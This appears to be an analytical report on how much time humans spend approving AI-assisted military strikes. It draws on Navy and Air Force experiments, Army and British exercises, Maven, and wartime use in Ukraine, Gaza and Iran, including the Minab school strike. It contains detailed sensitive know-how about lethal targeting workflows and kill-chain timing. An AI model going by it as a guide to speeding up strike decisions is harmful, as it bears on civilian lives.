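### Too many missiles, or too little to do

Older versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile flew to the target they had at launch and needed no further attention. The Tactical Tomahawk can receive a new target in flight, so somebody has to supervise it. Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, described a two-screen simulation of this job, in which a controller watches missiles and targets on a map and redirects missiles as the battle changes.

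In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) report an experiment with 42 US Navy personnel. Each participant had to redirect missiles to time-sensitive targets while doing other tasks, with 8, 12 or 16 missiles in the air. The missiles flew themselves, so participants only decided where to send them. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation.

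They concluded that performance drops once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. In the earlier queueing example, where reviews take 3 minutes on average, an approver reaches that point at 14 requests an hour. Average decision latency is then 10 minutes, which a headquarters might find tolerable, so errors may begin well before anyone sees the queue as a problem.

The 70% figure comes from one kind of task, and Cummings and Guerlain offer it only as a possible general rule. It fits reasonably well with studies of air traffic controllers, whose performance also declined when they handled 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. Cummings and Guerlain's results are among the most relevant to real targeting because their participants were in the Navy and the task resembled a real job.

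Participants also had to answer instant messages, and some concentrated on the messages so much that they neglected the missiles. Navy ships already used chat in operations, which made this task more realistic.

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2013) describes an experiment in which a person supervised several kinds of unmanned vehicle while software proposed new plans at one of three rates. Frequent proposals caused a high workload and worsened the whole system's performance. Participants who disagreed with the software about when to consider a new plan did particularly badly.

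In another simulation, the software made recommendations and operators could ask other agencies to postpone an attack. The operators became fixated on perfecting the whole schedule, although nobody needed a perfect one. An approver with ten good options may lose time in the same way, by looking for the best one when the first would do. The operators also tended to treat all probabilities alike when the display did not show uncertainty visually.

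Minimizing workload also has risks. In a long MIT simulation that gave participants very little to do, they paid less attention as time went on, though some still performed well. The best performers either concentrated extremely hard or used switches between tasks to stay engaged. An officer who waits all night to veto one bad strike may therefore have a harder job than the 70% rule implies.

### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

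In 2025, the US Air Force ran three two-week trials of AI planning tools in Las Vegas under the name DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software companies and an Air Force team wrote the tools during the trials. Most of the users were air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft during a mission, and their software was much newer than that used in the earlier experiments. The published gains in speed are very large, but most are for writing a plan, which comes before approval.

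In the first sprint, in April 2025, US and Canadian battle managers had to decide what to do about something on the battlefield, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying it. According to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an article written for the service's public affairs staff, they first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then through similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. With the software, their average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been, they produced three times as many valid solutions, and the machine's errors were "on par with human error".

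This is the most useful DASH result for the question of approval because it measures the time people and software took together, so it probably includes the people's own checking. But the Air Force did not publish the times in minutes, the number of participants or the error rates. The unaided scenario also came first, so some of the improvement could be practice. Practice alone is very unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but having half the teams start with the software would have shown how much it contributed.

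The second sprint was about matching weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people took about 16 minutes to produce three options, while the software produced ten in "roughly eight seconds", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software was thus 120 times faster for the set, or 400 times faster per option. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, said recommendations came 16 times faster. Ohlund's figure might include some human work that Claude's leaves out, but neither officer explained the difference.

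Claude's figure of eight seconds does not include time for a person to check the options. He said that some of the machine's options would not have worked, for subtle reasons such as the wrong sensor for the weather, and that a human would have to check them for the foreseeable future. Such mistakes take time and expertise to find.

Checking the options could easily take longer than the published time for generating them. If an officer needed two minutes per option, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than people needed to write three of their own. Since 70% of the options work, an officer who stopped at the first workable one would need about three minutes on average. The software would then still be about five times as fast as the team that took 16 minutes, instead of 120 times.

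Henley writes in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". In one case, 70% of its recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90%. Henley also reports that two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. At two minutes each, one officer would need 200 hours to check 6,000 solutions, so almost all of them would have to go unread, and the ranking would determine which ones a person sees.

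In the third sprint, teams from the United States, Canada and Britain planned complete courses of action, with routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid (Henley 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). The Air Force describes the software as "up to 90%" faster, though a drop from 19 minutes to under one would be a reduction of about 95%.

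The comparison of 97% with 48% favours the software in several ways. It sets the best of the tools against typical human performance. The Air Force did not publish scores for the other tools, or say who judged the plans and whether the judges knew which ones a machine had written. Ohlund himself listed caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put people outside their normal training and under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people and the software all received some 20 pages of documents beforehand, and only the people forgot parts of them. The company with the best score had also carefully cleaned up all the data first.

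Even so, a rise from 48% to 97% is too large to dismiss. The best tool probably did write better plans than the human participants for unfamiliar problems with well-prepared data. A military staff often faces unfamiliar problems, but it will rarely have data that clean.

One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The figure of less than a minute does not include the time a person would need to complete them. Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of battle management.

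MASH, a follow-up in May 2026, combined three kinds of tool in one workflow. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could do five or six in that time with the software, according to Henley in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. That is 8 to 12 minutes per tasking, but the figure rests on one person's estimate, and the team had also had a week of practice. Ohlund said the data were still being analyzed, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

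Ohlund also said that a battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber attack and instead prepares options for a general's approval. Any time the general takes would therefore add to Sochia's 8 to 12 minutes.

| Trial | Task | People alone | With software | Is a person's checking in the software time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Choose an action | Not published | One-seventh of the time | Probably |
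| DASH 2, 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 16 minutes for three options | 8 seconds for ten | No |
| DASH 3, 2025 | Write a full plan | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | No |
| MASH, 2026 | All three tasks | 50 to 60 minutes for one tasking | Five or six taskings in the same time | Probably the team's, but not the commander's |

The Air Force has since run another sprint, with a Space Force officer in charge of the crew. According to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, researchers collected workload data, and one organiser said good software can free up an operator's attention. That could matter more than speed if the operator uses the attention for checking.

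### How many errors an approver has to catch

Approval can also make decisions worse, because people reject good advice as well as bad. If r is the share of recommendations that are right, c the share of wrong ones that the approver stops, and o the share of right ones that the approver wrongly overrules, then approval changes the share of correct outcomes by:

(1 − r) × c − r × o

Suppose an approver stops half of the wrong recommendations and overrules 5% of the right ones. With the 80% reliable automation of 2007, approval adds 10 percentage points of accuracy and loses 4, so it is clearly worth having. With a tool that is right 97% of the time, the same approver adds 1.5 points and loses almost 5. Measured by accuracy alone, it would be better to use the tool without an approver.

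But accuracy alone is a bad measure when one kind of error kills civilians and the other loses a chance to strike. In the 97% case, the approver is still worth having if a wrong strike is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a missed one. Most commanders would presumably put the ratio far higher. The calculation assumes that the approver stays just as alert when errors become rare, which is doubtful.

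In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Approving a strike is a different task, but it also requires a person to keep looking for something rare. If better software makes errors rarer, each approver could therefore miss a larger share of those that remain.

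How well people catch rare errors is also hard to measure. To estimate an approver's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points, a researcher needs around 100 wrong recommendations. If 3% are wrong, that means more than 3,000 reviews, or over 100 hours at two minutes each. Researchers usually avoid this by making the machine wrong much more often than a real one should be, as in the 60% and 80% conditions of the 2007 experiment. Participants then have more reason to be suspicious than they would in a headquarters where the software has been right all week.

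Laboratory experiments provide fairly good evidence that people decide faster with reliable advice and that they accept a worrying amount of bad advice. The evidence on how long a careful approval takes is much weaker. The 2007 experiment recorded both speed and accuracy, but one person did the whole task. In a real headquarters, the approver has to be briefed on somebody else's work, may ask a lawyer, and can send the request back. Those conversations could take most of the time, and participants who work alone don't have them.

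Participants in these experiments face no real consequences, which could bias the results in either direction. An officer who may have to explain a family's death to an inquiry has reason to look longer than a student does and to ask for another pass by the drone. But the officer may also know that overruling the software will be hard to defend if the target later fires a missile, while accepting its recommendation will look reasonable in the record. Fear of blame might then make the officer approve faster.

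## Military exercises and demonstrations

Military exercises include a headquarters staff, which laboratory experiments leave out. The staff works over a real network, argues about priorities and sometimes fires live ammunition. But exercises rarely have a control group, and most of the published times come from officers running the programme or companies selling the equipment. None of the accounts below gives the number of trials on which its time is based.

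### Twenty minutes to 20 seconds

The most repeated claim comes from Project Convergence, a series of US Army trials that began at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, in August 2020. Army officials told reporters there that they had cut the sensor-to-weapon time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. C4ISRNET's *Inside the Army's futuristic test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that this time was measured from when a sensor collected the data to when a weapon received the order to engage. The result depended on network quality and the number of relays the data passed through.

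The 20-second figure began as a goal. *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* (Lacdan, 2020), an Army News Service article from before the demonstrations, reports that General John Murray, head of Army Futures Command, wanted teams to see and hit a target in under 20 seconds. Murray claimed "some success" already, according to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, but in that article the time was measured only until the artillery opened fire. Roque (2020), who watched the demonstrations for the defence publisher Janes, described the goal in *Lessons learned* as a 20-second "decision-making cycle" and thought the Army had apparently met it.

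Those versions variously end the 20 seconds at the order, the shot or the impact. Impact within 20 seconds was impossible in at least one engagement, in which a cannon fired at a target 40 km away. The shell would have had to average 2 km a second, about twice the speed at which a howitzer shell leaves the barrel.

Murray himself was later more cautious. In *Project Convergence*, he and Hagner write that a traditional call for fire takes 10 to 20 minutes and that Firestorm, software that recommends which weapon to use, took under 30 seconds at Yuma. That is at least 20 to 40 times faster, compared with 60 times in the popular version. Fox News quoted that version as "as much as 20 minutes" falling to "as little as 20-seconds in some cases", which compares the slowest old time with the fastest new one.

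The 20 seconds included some human approval. Operators accepted Firestorm's recommendation with a few mouse clicks, and Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the event, said a person agreed to shoot at each target. In some engagements, operators first sent a drone to confirm what the software had found. But none of these accounts mentions a lawyer or an estimate of civilian harm, and operators on a test range don't have to watch for aid convoys. If such checks had added three minutes, the total would have been 3 minutes 20 seconds, still only one-sixth of 20 minutes.

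The system was also fragile. Roque saw several misfires, and *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise* (Lacdan, 2020) reports that the demonstrations missed some targets. The Army had built a network for the event, and Coffman admitted that it would not be enough on a larger scale. Passing satellite data to the weapons had taken "weeks of hard coding". Twenty seconds is a believable time for a successful run on a prepared range, but it is not an average for an army in the field.

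The 2021 event had a better baseline. Lieutenant General James Richardson, then acting head of Army Futures Command, said in a discussion published as CSIS's *Project Convergence* that soldiers at the Army's National Training Center took an average of 14 minutes from seeing an enemy to putting rounds on the target. He said the 2021 trials cut this to "seconds". The two times are hard to compare, because the first came from units fighting a mock enemy across open desert and the second from a technology trial. Richardson also gave no exact figure for the trials, although the Army had more than 300 people collecting and analysing data there and could presumably have provided one.

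Gary Lambert, who led that analysis, said the teams had concentrated on the final steps of the targeting sequence and paid less attention to getting satellites into position and keeping them there. Measuring time from when an image arrives leaves out the wait for a satellite to pass overhead, which could be much longer than all the later steps combined.

The 2021 trials also showed how faster links could leave an approver with less information to check. On some days, automatic position reports used 96% of the network's capacity. Colonel Toby Magsig, who directed the event, expected commanders in a future war to approve strikes using small amounts of data instead of live video. This would reduce the load on the network, but an officer who sees only coordinates and a label would be unlikely to notice that a lorry had been mislabelled as a launcher.

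The Army's newer programme, Next Generation Command and Control, puts a division's data into one shared layer that every headquarters can use. Osborn (2026), writing for the defence site Warrior Maven about trials with the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions, describes times falling from minutes to "milliseconds" in one passage and to seconds in another. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division told him that calls for fire are now faster and more accurate. Osborn gives no measured time for a complete engagement and cites no official test report, so his article is evidence that officers like the system, but not of its speed. Milliseconds might be right for moving a message between computers, but nobody can read a strike request that quickly, so any human approval must have happened before or after the transfer.

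### ASGARD

The British Army tested its targeting network, ASGARD, with the 4th Light Brigade in Estonia in May 2025. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army, said of the time to see, decide and strike, "What took hours, now takes minutes." The British Army announcement that quotes him does not include the actual times. His description would fit a fall from six hours to 10 minutes, a 36-fold improvement, or a fall from two hours to 50 minutes, which is less than threefold.

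According to Calibre Defence's *Project ASGARD; the British Army’s path to doubling lethality* (2025), staff in a headquarters used to turn their chairs to explain to one another what was on their separate screens. With ASGARD, software identifies a vehicle in a drone's video and sends its type and position to the other systems in a standard format. The commander follows the battle on a shared display and decides what to attack. Another program then handles the legal review, the estimate of civilian harm and the choice of weapon. The call for fire goes to the artillery or a strike drone only after these steps.

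The checks therefore come before the strike, and Walker's "minutes" probably include them. It would be useful to know how many of those minutes the checks took, and whether a lawyer examined each target or only confirmed what the program displayed. The exercise also used few sensors and weapons, although ASGARD connected 850 soldiers through smartphones, according to Breaking Defense's *UK’s Project ASGARD plots next steps following live trials in Estonia* (2025). Calibre Defence points out that the network depends on radio links that Russia is well equipped to jam.

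Defence sources told Breaking Defense that a future ASGARD could select weapons by itself and attack "upon final confirmation by commanders 'on-the-loop'". The phrase describes the commanders as on the loop, but a weapon that waits for their confirmation is under in-the-loop control.

Later claims about ASGARD concern planning time and daily strike capacity instead. In June 2026 Walker said that the planning cycle for a corps, a formation of tens of thousands of soldiers, had fallen from 72 hours to one, according to Digi24's *Un moment «tanc versus cal» al secolului nostru*, which cites Business Insider. Most of that planning happens before anyone has a particular target to approve. He also said that a corps could strike up to ten times as many targets in a day.

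*ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network* (West, 2026) reports a claim by the manufacturer, ARX Robotics, that its ground robots made the army's "sense-decide-effect" process ten times faster during an exercise in Kenya. ARX doesn't say how long the process took with or without the robots. If the entire process became ten times faster and approval took as long as before, approval took up at most a tenth of the original time. The robots would then have removed a delay in finding and reporting targets, as one would expect of robots that watch a road.

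The Ministry of Defence seems to believe that decisions still take too long. In January 2026 it gave contracts to 26 companies under a framework that focuses on the "Decide" part of the sequence, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, which studies the wider network that includes ASGARD, recommends exercises at realistic scale that check battlefield outcomes as well as data sharing.

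### How Maven turns a detection into an order

The Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, does much the same work as ASGARD. The 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, helped develop it. Three accounts together give a fairly complete picture of how a target moves through the system: CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), and a targeting officer's description in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*.

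1. Software searches satellite or drone images and draws a yellow box around each possible target. The detection appears on a map that the whole staff can see.
2. Analysts accept or reject the label. With an artillery intelligence officer, they then compare the target with standards the commander has already approved, which set out the most valuable targets, how good the information must be and how to attack each kind.
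3. Staff send accepted targets to a part of Maven called Target Workbench and put them in order of priority.
4. Maven suggests aircraft, guns or other weapons and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. A user chooses one.
5. The request goes through the chain of command for approval. The order then reaches the artillery's fire-control computers or an air operations centre.
6. Staff watch the strike through their sensors, and analysts record the damage.

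People therefore confirm the label, the target, the weapon and the strike, though one person may give several of these confirmations. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, one user selects a detection, compares weapons and orders the strike from a single screen. The standards in the second step also act as partial pre-authorisation, because the commander has decided in advance which kinds of target deserve attention.

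Much of the time Maven saves was probably spent handling data rather than making judgements. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the programme, said analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Taken literally, Cukor's figures mean that software could make the work 33 times faster by eliminating the time spent on data collection, but any further large gain would require reducing the time spent on analysis.

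CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rates to support this. The check in the second step matters. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed the detection software getting worse as the weather changed and had the developers improve it.

### Twenty people and 743 minutes

The corps tested Maven in Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series it has run about every three months since December 2020. According to MeriTalk (2024), Brigadier General John Cogbill told a conference in August 2024 that a "digital target pass" took 743 minutes in the first exercise. By the time of the conference, the corps could do it in under a minute.

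A target pass sends a target from the people who found it to the people who will later shoot at it. Cogbill did not say whether the time included approval. The 743 minutes, more than 12 hours, came from a first attempt with an unfamiliar system. Three months earlier, other Army officers had used 20 minutes as the slow, traditional time for a whole call for fire. Scarlet Dragon's task was harder because staff had to find small targets in satellite images of large areas, but much of the improvement may have come from getting a new system to work.

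Part of the speed came from sending less data. *The AI-enhanced kill chain* (The Ploughshares Monitor, 2022), citing The Economist, reports that satellites in the October 2021 exercise sent compact estimates of a target's position instead of detailed pictures. Another sensor can use such an estimate immediately, but an approver who wants to see the target has to wait for a picture from another source.

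Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that with Maven, about 20 people in the corps' targeting cell matched the performance of the time-sensitive targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. This well-known figure compares staff numbers, though people sometimes treat it as a measure of speed. Probasco does not report how long either cell took.

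She and her colleagues interviewed members of the corps, officials and contractors, and attended a development exercise in June 2023. They do not specify which measure of performance the two cells shared, such as targets per day or time per target. The head counts may also cover different jobs. The figure above 2,000 probably includes much of the air operations centre and analysts elsewhere, while the figure of 20 excludes the engineers from at least 21 companies who were developing and adjusting the software. The 2003 staff also worked in shifts through a real war, with friendly troops and civilians near the targets.

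Even if the fair comparison were between 100 people and 500, Maven would still let one person do the work of five. The effect on human approval depends on which people the software replaced. A headquarters loses little if they were copying coordinates from one screen to another, but it loses a check if some of them were second analysts who looked at the same video and disagreed.

### A thousand decisions an hour

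Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually allow a thousand good targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, 20 people would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. If two people had to look at every target, each would have 36 seconds. If everyone stayed below the 70% workload at which performance began to fall in the Navy missile experiment, they would have about 50 seconds of one person's time per decision instead of 72. One commander who personally approved all thousand would have 3.6 seconds for each.

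Decisions to dismiss a target also count toward the goal, which makes it more realistic than it looks from those numbers. If 950 of the thousand detections are haystacks, duplicates or tanks already destroyed, and analysts can reject each one in 20 seconds, almost 18 minutes of staff time remain for each of the other 50. That is enough to check with a second sensor and quickly estimate civilian harm.

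Approval would still be a bottleneck, because a single approver would have 72 seconds for each of those 50 targets. If each review took three minutes and the same 70% limit on workload applied, the headquarters would need four people with the authority to approve strikes. It would also have to trust that the 950 rapid rejections were correct.

The corps practices for the goal in an exercise called "1,000 Decisions an hour". In June 2023, it put analysts under stress by giving them thousands of detections from the Middle East, the Indo-Pacific and Europe. According to the targeting officer's account, the Army Research Laboratory and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency collected the results to improve future software. The account does not say how many decisions the analysts made in an hour, or how many were right.

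### Two hours for a sensitive target

The same officer, Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, gives one of the few published figures for how long an approval process takes. Some targets need a Sensitive Target Approval and Review, which sends the request above the joint force commander. During Scarlet Dragon Oasis in January 2023, he writes, the corps and US Central Command showed they could complete this review "within two hours" using Maven.

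| Trial | Earlier time | New time | What the clock covers | Approval inside? | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Convergence 2020, popular version | 20 minutes | 20 seconds | Data collected to weapon ordered to engage | An operator's consent | Army officials, in C4ISRNET |
| Project Convergence 2020, Army article | 10 to 20 minutes | Under 30 seconds | Call for fire, exact end points not stated | Not stated | Murray and Hagner |
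| Project Convergence 2021 | 14 minutes on average | "Seconds" | Target seen to rounds on target | Not stated | Lieutenant General Richardson |
| Scarlet Dragon, 2020 to 2024 | 743 minutes | Under a minute | Passing a target to the shooter | Not stated | Brigadier General Cogbill |
| Scarlet Dragon Oasis, 2023 | Not stated | Within two hours | Review of a sensitive target | The review is the approval | Chabrier-Montijo |
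| ASGARD, Estonia, 2025 | "Hours" | "Minutes" | See, decide and strike | Probably | General Walker |
| ASGARD, 2026 | 72 hours | One hour | A corps planning cycle | Not stated | General Walker |
| ASGARD with robots, Kenya, 2026 | Not stated | A tenth of it | Sense, decide and effect | Not stated | ARX Robotics |
| Next Generation Command and Control, 2026 | Minutes | "Milliseconds" or seconds | Sensor to shooter | Not stated | Osborn |

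Suppose a strike needed both the Project Convergence sequence and the two-hour review, one after the other. Faster links would cut the sequence from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, but the total would fall only from 140 minutes to just over 120, or by 14%. This is the clearest example in these exercises of approval time removing most of the benefit of faster links.

The two-hour figure applies to only a small group of targets, because most strikes never need this review. The buildings that often do need it will still be there after two hours. Chabrier-Montijo doesn't say how many targets the staff tried, when the two hours began, or whether real senior officials or stand-ins gave the answers. A cabinet member in a crisis might take longer to answer than someone expecting the call during an exercise.

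Two hours is usually too long for a mobile target. A launcher that stays 30 minutes on average, as in the earlier model, has about a 2% chance of still being there by then. Faster links would barely help unless staff obtained authorisation before the launcher appeared.

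## AI-assisted targeting in recent wars

Nobody can repeat a wartime strike without the AI software to see what difference it made. Officials publish target counts and a few before-and-after claims, but most of what outsiders know about how long people spend on approval comes from unnamed soldiers and officials. The evidence comes mostly from official sources in Ukraine, mostly from anonymous sources in Gaza, and from both in the 2026 war with Iran.

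### Artillery fire in Ukraine

Coordinating artillery fire by hand could take 15 to 20 minutes or longer from the moment an observer detected the target until the guns opened fire, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain*. Murray and Hagner give a similar figure for a traditional call for fire in the US Army. The ministry calls the time from detection to engagement the primary measure of effectiveness on the battlefield, but it does not give that time for its current software.

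GIS Arta is a Ukrainian program that passes each target to a suitable gun. *The Times* of London reported in 2022 that it had cut the targeting delay from 20 minutes to about one, a claim that is often cited. The claim is plausible because the program replaces a series of radio calls. But it covers the system in general, and the report gives neither a count of fire missions nor a separate time for the commander's approval.

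The ministry also says AI can save analysts up to 90% of the time they spend searching images and video for signs of the enemy. Most of that search happens before anyone has detected the target, so the saving falls outside the 15 to 20 minutes. It could still matter more than a faster call for fire, because an army can't fire on a target it hasn't found. Avengers, the ministry's recognition program, identifies 70% of enemy equipment in real time and analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month. The ministry does not give the rate at which the program mistakes something harmless for a target, which an approver would also want to know.

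The ministry says that, in principle, a human makes the final decision to engage, and the harm an error could cause limits how much a system may do by itself. Developers must comply with ethical requirements to receive grants from Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster. Approval is probably quick for artillery near the front, where few civilians remain and the officer already knows where friendly troops are, but this is a guess based on the setting.

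### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Aviv Kochavi, the Israeli military's chief of staff until January 2023, told the news site Ynet later that year that his forces used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year. He said a new system had produced 100 in a day and that the military had attacked half of them. He was comparing a day of fighting with a whole year, and his figures do not show how long anyone spent on each target.

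The best-known account of hurried approval is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about the war that began in October 2023. They described Lavender as a program that scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

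The officers also told Abraham that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found Lavender about 90% accurate and then adopted its lists. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. Checking only the target's sex would have caught few of these errors, because it can't show that a man was wrongly listed.

That officer handled dozens of targets a day. Checking fifty targets would take 17 minutes at 20 seconds each, or just over four hours at five minutes each, which one person could manage unless other duties filled the day. The decisions did not have to be instant either. The officers said that another program alerted them when a marked man entered his home, and that the bombing sometimes came hours later. If they are right, the checks were short more because of orders and habit than because of a lack of time.

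In a statement to *The Guardian*, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that international law allows an attack. The statement gave no figure for how long these reviews take.

The denial is hard to reconcile with a public talk at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. The head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that finds unknown members of armed groups by their resemblance to known ones. However, officers could still have checked each suggested name carefully, so the talk does not show whether 20-second checks were normal.

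Later reporting has revealed more about who could approve strikes than about how long approval took. A *New York Times* investigation, *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (2024), found that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, the limit had rarely reached 10. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it followed the law. Much of the speed of the early bombing may therefore have come from letting lower-ranking officers approve strikes, which would have shortened waits for approval with or without Lavender.

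### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. That comparison is doubtful because the 1991 Gulf War air campaign often had more than 1,000 aim points a day, although one target can contain several. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book *Project Maven*, also said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first-day count "doesn't have to be because of AI".

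The pace then fell. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* put the total at 11,000 by the 32nd day, an average of about 320 a day after the first day. In early April, Manson put it at more than 12,000. That suggests somewhat more than 100 a day by then, though both totals are rounded.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks treats this as the time available for each decision. That would be right if a single person approved every strike, one after another, on the day itself. But if 20 reviewers worked in parallel round the clock, each target could have 29 minutes of one person's time. (Filling 20 posts round the clock takes about 60 people on eight-hour shifts.)

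Much higher rates may be possible. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which draws on Manson's reporting. At 5,000 targets a day, even 20 reviewers would have less than six minutes for each one.

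| Pace | Single approver | Four approvers | 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day (first day in Iran) | 86 seconds | 5.8 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 320 a day (average for the next month) | 4.5 minutes | 18 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 5,000 a day (capacity claimed for Maven) | 17 seconds | 69 seconds | 5.8 minutes |

People can review fixed targets well before a war, but the table only allows for review on the day of the strike. If 20 people had worked eight hours a day for two weeks on the first 1,000 targets, they would have had more than two person-hours for each. By Little's law, the rate of strikes alone is not enough to calculate how long targets spent in review.

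Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which makes Maven, said in an interview rebroadcast by Democracy Now! that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months. For Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. His figures are probably loose, since they would make the Iran planner at least 1,300 times as productive as the planners of 2003. Taken literally, they would leave 3.6 minutes per target, including reading time, if the planner worked 60-hour weeks.

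Official statements about speed are vaguer. Manson told Hendrix that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said AI had shortened processes that used to take hours or days, sometimes to seconds. In her account, the command did not specify which processes. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, said humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. Both statements could be true even if the time humans spend on each decision had become very short.

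Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but came to trust it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on the screen. He had little information about why the software had flagged them. According to GZERO Media, Manson concludes that the process has become so fast that people are gradually losing the ability to cross-check.

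The account resembles the automation bias seen in laboratory experiments, but it concerns one person and includes no error rate. In Maven, a click can confirm that an object is a truck without approving an attack on it, and a person using an accurate system would also accept almost every recommendation. The troubling detail is that he could not see the reasons for the recommendations, so he would have clicked the same way on a bad one.

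### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account, by Bloomberg and republished by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The inquiry's report was still unpublished on 23 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The military had also delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN.

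The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and a US database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, an error that was years old. By 2017, walls separated the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019, a US analyst noticed changes and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

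Targeting officials used seven-year-old images that did not show the school, according to a *New York Times* report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. This seems to conflict with the commercial images, because a picture from about 2019 should have shown walls finished in 2017. The officials may have had an older or less detailed image than the report suggests.

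Staff loaded the site into Maven with its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare such lists and assess how each target served the operation's aims. Maven did much of this work in several minutes, people involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg. Some Central Command personnel expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

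Specialists in reducing civilian harm never looked at the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for this work, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Their review was not mandatory, though it had become routine. One specialist checking 1,000 targets in a day, without sleep, would have had about 86 seconds for each, while ten specialists working eight-hour days for two weeks would have had about 67 minutes. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school, but the specialists' usual work included mapping the civilians around a target.

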